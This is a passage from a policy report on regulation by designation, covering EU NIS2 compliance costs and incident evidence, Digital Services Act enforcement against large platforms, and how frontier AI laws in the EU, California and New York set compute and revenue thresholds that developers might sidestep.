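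Utilities must check all their sources of software patches every 35 days, identify the security patches and document the review. Many suppliers do not label security patches separately, so staff must sort them by hand. A participant who had worked in all four roles called this probably the industry's biggest waste of time. The rule has a sound purpose, because utilities that never look for patches will miss important ones. But staff spend these hours sorting and recording every patch, including trivial ones, instead of fixing the most dangerous flaws first.

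The standards also treat even small errors as violations. As one participant put it, "99.9% effectiveness is still non-compliant". Suppose a utility reviews each of its 600 software products ten times a year. If it completes 99.9% of these 6,000 reviews on time, it still commits six violations a year and has to report each one. It can avoid them by having staff check the records twice, but those staff then have less time for work that the standards do not require.

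Audit work can raise a company's spending and staff numbers without increasing the time it has for other security work. One consultant recalled a company that spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence for an audit, roughly a year's work for one person. If the company had five security staff, the audit would have taken a fifth of their time that year. Hiring a sixth person would raise staff spending by a fifth, but would only restore the time lost to the audit. In a survey, the company would appear to have responded well to regulation.

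Companies that hire no extra staff may be affected more than those that do. Half of the organisations in the 2020 EU survey hired no one to comply with the directive. Either the directive required little of them, or their existing staff did the work in addition to, or instead of, other tasks.

Some of this paperwork is useful. A utility needs an accurate list of its devices and of changes to them to notice an intruder's changes, and some utilities would not keep such a list unless they had to. The EU surveys also suggest that compliance and security can improve together. In the latest edition, 45% of organisations said that their security spending had improved their compliance, 41% said that it had improved how they identify and reduce risks, and only 4% said that they had seen no measurable improvement.

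The participants suggested ways to reduce the cost without dropping the rules. Twelve wanted evidence to be easier to collect, for example through automation, and fourteen supported less frequent audits for utilities that had done well in earlier ones. Seven said that smaller utilities want detailed instructions because they lack the staff to design their own solutions, while large ones can cope with more freedom.

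### Whether incidents have fallen

The most important gap in the evidence on critical infrastructure is that neither ENISA's surveys nor the interviews with grid specialists measure whether covered operators suffer fewer or milder incidents than similar operators outside the rules.

The surveys' incident figures do not show what effect the directive had. In 2020, 59% of organisations said they had experienced a major incident, but all the organisations surveyed were under the directive, leaving no comparison group, and each decided for itself what counted as major. The typical cost of an incident was between €250,000 and €500,000 in the 2020 survey, while the 2021 survey gave a median of €100,000. The apparent fall probably comes from adding 22 countries to a survey that had covered only five large ones.

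Official incident reports are also hard to interpret, because designation changes how many incidents operators report. Suppose that operators suffer 100 serious incidents a year and report 20 of them. A new law then reduces the number of incidents to 60 and requires operators to report them, and they report 48. The official count more than doubles even though incidents fall by 40%. Better detection also raises the count, because operators can report only the attacks they notice.

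Operators also disagree about what to report. All 22 participants in the grid study called the definition of a reportable incident unclear, particularly the duty to report attempted attacks, because a utility may face thousands of these a day. Eight said that utilities hesitate to report promptly because they do not trust the agencies receiving the reports. Simple totals can also be misleading. Attacks that flood a website with traffic made up 80% of the incidents that ENISA recorded in the year to June 2025, and a country could have far fewer of these without being any better protected against a blackout.

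The British government's 2020 review of its NIS rules came too early to measure any fall in incidents. Even a worthwhile improvement might take many years to detect. Suppose the rules cut each operator's annual chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 10,800 yearly records of covered operators and as many of similar uncovered ones. Britain had 610 covered organisations, so by this rough calculation the study would take almost 18 years.

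A study could get an answer sooner by pooling several countries or by using an outcome that occurs more often, such as hours of interrupted service. It would also need data that do not depend on the operators' own reports, such as insurance claims or public records of outages.

### NIS2 and a possible better test

NIS2 covers 18 critical sectors (Law Society of Ireland, *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill*, 2026). It newly covers companies that manage IT systems for others, which matter more than their size suggests because a flaw in one supplier's systems can expose all its customers. In the latest ENISA survey, 45% of these companies took more than three months to patch critical systems, and 43% had not tested their security in the past year.

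Member states had until 17 October 2024 to put NIS2 into national law. The next month the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for missing the deadline, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. In July 2026 it took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the Court of Justice, asking for a lump sum and daily penalties until each country notifies full implementation, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Ireland was still facing sanctions in late August. The Commission has also proposed amendments to clarify the directive's requirements, according to Cork Safety Alerts' *Ireland Referred to EU Court of Justice Over Delayed Cybersecurity Law*.

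It is therefore too early to judge NIS2 by its results. Because countries imposed the new duties on the same kinds of operators at different times, a difference-in-differences study could compare newly covered sectors in the countries that acted early with the same sectors in the four that were late. ENISA's 2024 edition described these sectors before the new rules took hold, which provides a starting point.

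Such a comparison could still make NIS2 look less effective than it is, because operators in the late countries knew that the rules were coming and may have prepared for them. ENISA's latest sample also averages only 40 organisations per country, spread over many sectors. Surveying the same organisations every year would make the comparison much more reliable, since changes in who answered could no longer shift the median.

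## What very large platforms changed after designation

Very large online platforms publish far more about their safety work than power or water companies do, because the Digital Services Act requires it. Anyone can read their yearly risk reports and download records of their moderation decisions. But almost all of this material dates from after the first designations in April 2023, so it is better evidence of what designated platforms do than of what designation changed.

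### The duties that come with designation

Designation is not a finding of wrongdoing, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining VLOP*, points out. Besides assessing and reducing its systemic risks, undergoing a yearly audit and giving researchers access to data, a designated platform must:

- assess its risks again before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on them
- keep a public, searchable record of the adverts it shows
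- offer users a feed that is not based on their personal profile
- set up a compliance department that is independent of its business side
- pay a yearly fee towards the cost of its supervision.

A platform that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2024). Smaller platforms face the same maximum but answer mainly to national authorities. Designation changes the rules a platform must follow and puts it under the Commission's supervision.

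Some of the Act's best-known rules also apply to platforms that were not designated. Smaller platforms must let users report illegal content and must explain why they removed a post, and all but the smallest must stop targeting adverts at children. The first designated platforms had to comply by the end of August 2023 and other platforms by 17 February 2024, so designation brought the deadline forward by about six months.

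### What the risk reports and audits contain

The platforms published their first risk assessments and audits in late 2024 (Scott, 2025, *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*). The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work with the Commission, reviewed a later round covering 23 platforms and two search engines in the year to 16 February 2026.

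All the companies named illegal content as a risk, and nearly all named the sale of illegal or unsafe products. Some of the passages the Board reproduces are very general. Booking.com recognised that "ill-intended users" might use its site to promote drugs or unlicensed accommodation. Temu attributed part of its risk to sellers outside the EU who may not know EU law. Both passages describe what other people might do on the service, but the Act also requires a platform to examine how its own design and algorithms add to the risk.

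The Commission fined Temu over its risk assessment in May 2026. According to Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, the Commission found that Temu had relied on general information about e-commerce instead of examining the risks of its own service, such as whether its recommendations promoted illegal products. The Commission also called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary" because Meta had not properly considered outside evidence about how many of them use Facebook and Instagram. That finding is preliminary, so Meta can still contest it.

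The Board also lists measures that platforms say they have taken, such as turning off autoplay by default for minors, raising the minimum age for livestreaming from 13 to 16, and checking products before sellers can list them. The Board usually attributes these to "some providers" without naming them or giving dates, so a reader cannot tell whether a measure is older than the Act or how many users it reached.

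The audits should be a better check, because an outside firm compares the platform's conduct with each duty and gives a positive or negative opinion. A month after receiving the audit, the platform must publish what it has done about the recommendations. The Board used both sets of documents but says that its report does not assess compliance, so the report does not show how often auditors found failings.

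Even a full count of failings would be hard to interpret. Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor, and one auditor may treat a slow reply to a researcher as a breach while another only comments on it, so two platforms that behaved identically could get different results. A platform's count could also fall from one year to the next because it changed auditors.

### What the moderation records show

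When a platform removes a post or limits its reach, it must explain the decision to the user and send a copy to a public database run by the Commission. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million of these records from 25 September 2023 to 25 January 2024. They came from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube.

The platforms made the vast majority of decisions automatically, and 99% of decisions applied across the whole European Economic Area. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported any decisions limited to particular countries. Automated decisions tended to be faster than those made by human moderators and were less often limited to certain countries.

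Fast automated removal works well for known images of child abuse because software can match them to existing copies. It is riskier for hate speech or satire, especially in languages with little online text for software to learn from. The database cannot show how serious this problem is, because platforms do not have to record the language of the post.

The records also cannot show what designation changed, because they begin in September 2023, after the duties took effect. Comparing EU countries would not help either, since the platforms apply nearly every decision in all of them.

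Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, studied the same eight platforms from March to October 2024 and counted 1.58 billion records. Their figures for the individual platforms add up to only about 1.33 billion, but even the lower total averages 5.4 million a day, about 50% more than in the earlier study. The platforms may have moderated more, hosted more posts or reported their decisions more fully.

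The number of removals, like the number of reported security incidents, is a poor guide to safety. Suppose users upload 1,000 harmful videos in a year and the platform removes 600. After it changes its design so that harmful videos spread less, users upload 500 in a year and it removes 350. Removals have fallen by over 40%, but the number of harmful videos left online has dropped from 400 to 150.

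Differences between platforms are also hard to interpret. Shahi and colleagues counted 646 million records from TikTok and 628,000 from X. Based on the companies' declared user numbers, that is nearly five records per TikTok user and about one for every 180 X users. The gap is so large that it probably reflects what each company reports at least as much as how carefully it moderates.

X's records are the least credible. It reported no delay for any of its decisions, which would mean it acted on every post the day it appeared. According to earlier research that Papaevangelou and Votta cite, X also reported to the database that it moderated entirely by hand, while acknowledging in its transparency reports that it used automated tools.

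### The 2024 European elections

Elections allow a more precise test, because the Act requires designated platforms to reduce risks to elections and the dates are known in advance. If this duty changed moderation, platforms might have acted on more posts, or more quickly, around the European Parliament elections of 6–9 June 2024.

Shahi and colleagues found no clear shift in either. They also examined five unusual spikes and could not connect most of them to the elections. On 10 May, for example, TikTok suspended many accounts but gave reasons too general to explain the suspensions.

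The researchers thought one spike was related to the elections. On 11 September, LinkedIn acted on a large number of comments that it labelled as harmful to elections or public debate, about 45 days after users had posted them. The researchers dated the comments to mid-July, shortly before the Parliament elected the Commission's president on 18 July. But 45 days before 11 September is 28 July, after that vote, so the connection rests mainly on LinkedIn's label.

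The lack of a shift does not prove that the platforms ignored the elections. They may already have been removing this kind of content, or may have recorded the extra removals under a general heading. The European Commission's web page *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms* credits the Act with improvements around the Slovak election of September 2023, including faster responses to reports from local authorities and more fact-checking. A platform could answer an election authority more quickly without removing more posts overall, so both accounts may be right. But the Commission gives no figures for these improvements, and researchers cannot check them in a database that counts only moderation decisions.

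### Moderators

The same web page mentions an overall increase in resources. Moderator numbers should be relatively easy to compare over time, because designated platforms must regularly report how many people moderate content in each EU language.

X, by contrast, cut its moderation staff. In May 2024 the Commission asked it for more information, after its transparency reports showed that it had almost 20% fewer moderators than in October 2023 and that they covered 7 EU languages instead of 11. The cut shows that a company can reduce its safety staff in the first year of its new duties. It does not prove that X became less safe, because software may have replaced some of the moderators.

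The most useful comparison of moderator numbers is between one company's successive reports, provided that it has not changed how it counts. Comparisons between companies are less reliable because a moderator who works in three languages may appear three times in one company's table and once in another's, and some companies depend more on contractors.

### Changes to the services

Designation seems to have changed some of what users see. TikTok, Facebook and Instagram now let people turn off the personalised feed, an option the Act requires only of designated services. The benefit depends on how many people use it, since a teenager who never opens the settings sees the same feed as before.

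Other changes the European Commission lists are harder to attribute to designation. Snapchat, Google and Meta stopped letting advertisers target minors, but the Act bans this on smaller platforms too. TikTok sets the accounts of users under 16 to private by default, but it announced that change in January 2021, nearly two years before the EU adopted the Act.

A new feature may also work badly. The Commission's page names Facebook and Instagram among the platforms with easy ways to report illegal content, but in October 2025 the Commission raised concerns about these tools in its preliminary findings against Meta. On 30 November 2026 it made Meta's promises to improve them legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*. Meta has four months to carry them out, so the improved tools may arrive more than three and a half years after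 its duties began.

Some companies changed their services much faster when the Commission put pressure on them. On 22 April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that gave users rewards for watching videos, and warned that it might order TikTok to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them within two days, and in August it made binding commitments to keep the rewards programme out of the EU. The Commission sent LinkedIn questions in March 2024 without opening formal proceedings, and in June LinkedIn announced a change to its targeted advertising.

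TikTok had a strong reason to act quickly, because the Commission could have ordered it to suspend the rewards before finishing its investigation. It could also give them up without changing its main app. Redesigning a feed or a complaints system costs more, and companies usually have years to argue about it.

### Fines and commitments

The European Commission can end a case by accepting a company's commitments, which then become binding, or by finding a breach and imposing a fine. A company that breaches the Act may also have to submit an action plan to fix the breach. The table gives the main outcomes up to the start of December 2026, mostly from the Commission's dated list of enforcement actions.

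| Service | Main subject | Proceedings opened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Rewards in TikTok Lite | April 2024 | Binding commitments, August 2024 |
| X | Checkmarks, advert records, data for researchers | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025; action plan accepted, July 2026 |
| TikTok | Advert records | February 2024 | Binding commitments, December 2025 |
| Temu | Risk assessment for illegal products | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026; action plan accepted, October 2026 |
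| AliExpress | Illegal products | March 2024 | Binding commitments, June 2025; €550 million fine, July 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram | Tools for reporting content and appealing decisions | April 2024 | Binding commitments, November 2026 |

The first fine came almost two years after the Commission opened its case against X. Two of the three breaches involved duties that come with designation: keeping a record of adverts and giving researchers access to public data. The third was the deceptive design of X's blue checkmark, which implied that X had verified who was behind an account. The ban on deceptive design also applies to smaller platforms. X now calls users with the checkmark "premium" instead of "verified", according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). It had six months from July to carry out the rest of its plan, which an outside auditor will check,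 and it is still appealing against the fine.

The Temu decision was the first under the Act's rules on risk assessment, which apply only to designated services. It is therefore the clearest example so far of the European Commission enforcing a duty that comes with designation. The Commission accepted Temu's action plan on 26 October 2026, so it is too early to tell whether shoppers now see fewer illegal products.

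AliExpress received the largest fine even though the Commission had accepted its commitments a year earlier. The fine covers the company's conduct until at least June 2025 (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). AliExpress called the fine disproportionate. It also said it had invested "substantial resources" in assessing and reducing risk, which may be true but is weak evidence of safety.

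Several more cases are open. In 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against Shein, Snapchat and Booking.com, and issued preliminary findings against TikTok, Meta and several pornography sites. On 3 December it preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough to protect users from scam adverts. Millions of these adverts had appeared billions of times in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*. The case concerns Meta's duties to assess and reduce risks, which designation was supposed to add.

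### Whether the measures work

Some accounts of the official view are more positive than these cases suggest. The Board published its first report on systemic risks in November 2025. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* said the report found that the platforms' measures were proving effective, and called its conclusions accommodating. The Polish regulator UKE likewise wrote in *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025) that the Board's report presented effective measures.

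The Board asks readers of its second report not to treat the measures it lists as best practice, or even as good practice, and adds that its first report did not identify any such practices either. The second report covers the risk of harm but not actual harm. The regulators have therefore mostly recorded what platforms say they do, without testing whether it works.

Critics think the platforms' own accounts are not enough. Sarah K, writing for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, argues that platforms "cannot mark their own homework" and must take account of independent research. The Commission has reached a similar conclusion in the cases it has investigated most closely. But it investigates platforms it suspects, so the reports it criticised may be worse than the rest.

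The scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram show that serious harm continued more than three years after Meta's duties began, but there might have been even more of these adverts without the duties.

Outside tests could help settle whether platforms changed after designation. In October 2025 Amnesty reported that TikTok was still steering vulnerable young people in France towards depressive and suicidal content. The European Board for Digital Services lists the investigation among its sources. A researcher could create test accounts for fictional 13-year-olds, record what the platform recommends, and repeat the test the same way every year. The results would measure what children are likely to see without relying on the company's records.

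### Designation or investigation

Platforms seem to comply fairly quickly with duties that specify a visible feature, such as an option to turn off the personalised feed. X, however, did not meet the specific duties on advert records and data access. Broader duties, such as assessing and reducing risk, leave companies more room to decide what is enough. The clearest changes under the broader duties came after the Commission had asked questions, opened a case or imposed a fine.

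This evidence favours investigation partly because the European Commission lists the commitments and action plans that came out of formal proceedings, but there is no similar list of improvements that services made on their own when they faced no proceedings. On 6 November 2026 the Commission listed 28 designated services. It had opened proceedings against 12 and sent only requests for information to another 11. The remaining five, including the three it designated in August, had received neither.

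The Commission can enforce the systemic risk duties only against designated services, so a platform that changes its design under investigation is partly responding to designation. Lawmakers need to know whether the duties work without active enforcement, because investigations are slow and need expert staff. The evidence on banks raises the same issue, since closer supervision seemed to influence whom they lent to more than the capital surcharge did.

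Stripchat could help separate the effect of the extra duties from the effect of being under investigation. On 27 May 2025, the Commission ended the site's designation and opened proceedings against Stripchat, Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos. Stripchat's extra duties stopped four months later, while the other three sites kept theirs. If Stripchat's moderation then got worse compared with the others, the duties were probably making a difference. There appears to be no published study of this. One site would be weak evidence, especially as its owner was fighting the original designation in court and had a reason to behave well.

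### Platforms just under 45 million users

A regression discontinuity study would compare services with slightly fewer than 45 million users to those with slightly more. There are too few services near that threshold for this to work, and they are too different from one another. Roblox is a gaming platform, XNXX a pornography site and Pexels a stock photo site, so a difference in how they protect children would reveal little about the effect of the threshold. Some services can also influence which side they are on by how they count their users.

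The comparison would also measure only part of the Act's effect, because services below the threshold must still follow its general rules. A service that expects to cross it soon may prepare early, as operators may have done before NIS2.

A better study would follow the same service before and after designation. ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox take on their extra duties at the end of December, four months after the Commission designated them. Smaller platforms have had to report their moderation decisions since February 2024, so Reddit and Roblox, unlike the platforms designated in 2023, should have records from before designation. Researchers could compare the changes at these two with changes at similar services that the Commission has not designated.

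Researchers can also compare the EU version of a service with the version in a country that has no similar law. If a safety feature appears only in the EU, the law is the most likely cause. But companies sometimes introduce a feature everywhere because that is simpler than running two versions, and then the law's effect would not show up in this comparison.

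## How frontier AI laws decide whom to cover, and how the tests could be avoided

The Digital Services Act counts a platform's users, while laws on advanced AI mostly measure training compute, which is the number of calculations, or FLOP, performed to train a model. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, lawmakers find this measure attractive because models tend to become more capable as developers use more compute to train them. The laws therefore use compute to estimate how capable a model is, and from that how dangerous it might be.

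### The tests

The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that number or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but must supply the evidence. These duties have applied since August 2025.

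The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It weighs seven criteria, including the model's benchmark results and number of users. Under the Digital Services Act, it cannot designate platforms that fall below that law's threshold. A company can ask the Commission to reassess a designated model after six months.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers two levels of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A "large frontier developer" also had gross revenues above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenues, in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model and must tell the state about serious safety incidents.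 Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly inform the state about the risks of models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, used a different test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that align the act with California's law. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same two thresholds as California and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

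Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The US federal government had a compute test from October 2023 to January 2025. President Biden's executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order, and Congress has not put a similar test into law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to a November article in Reason magazine. The bill would cover systems based on their abilities instead of the compute behind them.

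| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | More than 10^26 FLOP; also more than $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Same as California |
| Who counts | The company that provides the model in the EU | Whoever trained the model; affiliates count towards revenue | Same, for models with a link to New York |
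| Status starts | When the company reaches the threshold or knows that it will | When training starts; for the heavier duties, the year after revenue passes $500 million | Same, but no earlier than January 2027 |
| Status ends | When the Commission accepts the company's case | No end for frontier developers; large ones drop a level after a year at or below $500 million | Same as California |
| Who can change the number | The Commission | The Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | The Legislature, with yearly advice from a state office from 2028 |

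An earlier draft of California's SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust who was covered, but late amendments removed that power, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology must instead recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year thereafter. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments until 1 June 2026.

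### How many developers the tests cover

The California threshold probably covers about ten developers. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* cites a projection of around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If each developer has trained three to five of those 30 models, the total is six to ten developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) counted a similar five to ten US firms at the frontier in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, although the projection is not limited to US firms.

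Slightly fewer developers will meet both the compute test and the revenue test. Those that fail only the revenue test are mainly companies with a lot of investment but few sales. The EU covers more developers because its compute threshold is ten times lower and it has no revenue test. A reasonable guess is that it covers ten to twenty, but this is uncertain because developers often keep their training compute secret.

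New York will soon make it easier to count covered developers. The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires large frontier developers to file a statement, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. The state will publish a list of those that have filed, so rivals and journalists can see which developers are missing.

### Covering models or covering companies

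A law can cover particular models and place duties on whoever provides them, as the EU's does, or it can cover a company and apply to all its frontier AI work. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue for covering companies. They suggest including any firm that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to do so this year, though the figure is only illustrative.

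Their main reason is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal committee that was supposed to stop a dangerous release. A rule about the properties of models does not cover these dangers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that companies change more slowly than models. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, improved on earlier models mainly because it was trained to work through a problem before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it almost certain that it was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A test based on the company's budget would have covered OpenAI whichever model it released.

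A law could instead cover developers whose models have dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for these abilities, since finding one would bring on the regulation. Compute and spending do not have this problem, because a company tracks them whether or not it tests its models for danger.

The Institute for Law & AI argues for compute thresholds because developers can measure compute, officials can check it against records, and a company can estimate it before training begins, so it knows early whether the law will apply. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* adds that compute is difficult to manipulate and tracks performance more closely than alternatives such as the size of the model or of its training data. In its *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025) on a draft report for California, the institute also argued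 that governments use imperfect thresholds in other fields too. It accepts that lawmakers will need to update the thresholds.

The two disagree mainly about whether compute is hard to manipulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit unclear counting rules to keep models just below a threshold. Both can be right, because a developer would struggle to hide a month of work by tens of thousands of chips but might have a reasonable argument for leaving some of it out of the total. The disputes over Zalando and Stripchat were similarly about whether certain visitors should count, not whether they existed.

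A budget test also has problems. A private company's research spending is no easier for outsiders to check than its compute, and firms already have some freedom in deciding which costs to call research. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a test aimed at the largest companies would miss dangerous models from smaller ones if such models became common, and they do not claim to have a good answer to this.

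SB 53 combines the model-based and company-based approaches. A company comes under the law by training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the safety framework it must write covers governance and security across the whole company, including how it protects unreleased models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this kind of mixture as a sensible step towards a test based fully on the company.

### A fixed number that becomes both too strict and too lax

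The same threshold can cover too many models and miss dangerous ones. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, halving the compute needed for the same result. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 FLOP when California passed its law in September 2025 would take only 10^25 by early 2030, so a company could train an equally capable model well below the threshold.

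The number of models above the threshold would still grow, because compute is getting cheaper. About 200 models might exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, and regulators would have to spend time on many that are well behind the frontier. Raising the threshold would exclude these models but would also let more of the efficient ones escape coverage.

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, adjusted its compute threshold in two different ways as it moved through the legislature. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, so it would have caught efficient models. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped this part. The final version covered only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, so it would have excluded models above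 the compute threshold once falling prices made them cheap enough to train. SB 53 has neither adjustment. In the EU, the Commission can designate an efficient model by name.

### Which calculations count

Developers used to do nearly all of a model's training in one long run that taught it to predict text. They now do much more training after that run, especially reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that this later training grew from about 1% of the total to between 10% and 20% by 2025, and that observers expected it to keep growing.

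California and New York count later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" towards a model's total training compute. Otherwise, a developer could easily avoid the law by stopping the first run early and doing the rest of the training later. For example, if the first run takes 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP and later training makes up 20% of the total, the total is just over 10^26 FLOP and the model is covered.

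Training runs often crash and restart from a saved copy, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer must count the repeated part twice. They also ask whether an experiment that fails to improve the model counts. If a developer plans a run of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and has to repeat a tenth of it, counting the repeated part raises the total to 1.045 × 10^26. This puts the developer over the 10^26 threshold and changes its legal status without making the model any more dangerous.

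The New York State Senate's original bill, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), left more out. It also required a model to have cost more than $100 million, but counted only the cost of "the final training run", at average cloud prices "as reasonably assessed" by the developer. A company could have reduced its figure by moving work from the final run into earlier ones. The amended law drops the cost test.

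### Models that learn from other models

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives it many of the large model's abilities with far less compute. New York's original bill covered a distilled model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. The amended law, like California's, has no such rule, so a distilled model is covered only if its own training uses more than 10^26 FLOP.

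A company that distils its own model is still covered, because training the large model made it a frontier developer, but it does not have to publish a report when it releases the small one. The gap matters more when another company does the distilling, because that company may never have trained a large model itself and would then fall outside the law entirely.

The EU goes further on paper, because the Act's preamble also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material that a model produces. This may make little difference in practice. Suppose that a large model uses 10^12 FLOP to write one token, a fragment of a word, and writes a trillion tokens to train a small one. Those tokens take 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. If the small model's own training takes another 10^24, the total is still a fifth of the threshold. The Commission's power to designate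 a model by name would work better here than more careful counting.

### Capability gained after training

Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they have longer to think. This thinking uses compute after training, each time somebody runs the model, and none of the compute tests counts it. A company can also split a large task between dozens of small models that work in parallel. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such a system is less dangerous than one big model just because each part took less compute to train.

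Small models are cheaper to run, so developers have a commercial reason to build them and have them use more compute on each answer. The threshold can therefore become less accurate even if nobody is trying to avoid it. Regulators could not fix this simply by adding the compute that customers use, because the total would then rise with a model's popularity. An ordinary chatbot with a billion users might count as more dangerous than a specialised system with ten.

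The weakness has had limited effect so far. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold lawmakers set now. California already covers a developer with one such model, and a large developer's safety framework must address the company's governance as well as its models.

### Training divided between companies

California's law adds up the revenues of a company and its affiliates, but it does not clearly do the same for compute. To count as a frontier developer, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, then hands it to another subsidiary of the same parent, which adds another 6 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it is a frontier model. Read literally, however, the law leaves no frontier developer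 to hold responsible, because neither subsidiary used more than 10^26 FLOP.

A court might reject that reading, and it is harder to argue in New York, where the law's definition of a "person" includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". The two subsidiaries would probably count as one person under that definition. SB 53's own list of definitions does not include "person".

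Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a similar way around their budget test, in which a firm spreads its research spending over several companies. They are not very worried, because courts and regulators have long experience of looking behind corporate structures in banking, bankruptcy and labour law. There are also so few frontier developers that a sudden reorganisation would be obvious.

Compute thresholds are harder to apply when two unrelated companies train the same model in turn, which can happen because many developers release models that anyone can download and modify. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25, they are not acting in concert. Depending on whether the law adds their computation together, either neither is a frontier developer or the second becomes one after doing less than a fifth of the computation. SB 1047 would have covered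 a company that modified an already covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million.

Under New York's original bill, a buyer who acquired all the rights to a frontier model took over the seller's duties. The current definitions in both states depend on who trained the model, so a buyer that has never trained a frontier model does not become a frontier developer by owning one.

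### Models that stay inside the company

A company may use its best model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. California requires the public report only when a developer makes a model available to others. Large frontier developers must also assess the risks of internal use and send the state a summary, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers don't have to do this, although they must still report serious incidents.

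The EU Act covers models that a company places on the EU market. According to its preamble, this excludes models the company uses only for internal processes, as long as these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights in the EU. A developer that used a model only to help design its successor could try to rely on this exception, but that use might count as essential to a product if the company intends to sell the successor.

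Keeping a powerful model private means giving up the income from selling it, so few companies would do it only to avoid a report. But a company that expects to gain more from using the model itself, for example in research or on the financial markets, has a commercial reason to keep it private, and the lighter rules give it another.

### Gross and net revenue

The revenue test determines which frontier developers have the heavier duties. A developer that sells through a cloud company can report either the full price that customers pay or only the share it keeps. If customers pay $600 million for its models through a partner that takes 20%, its revenue is $600 million under the first method and $480 million under the second, which is below the threshold. SB 53 refers to "annual gross revenues" but has no rule for this case, so a developer could argue that the partner's share was never its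 revenue.

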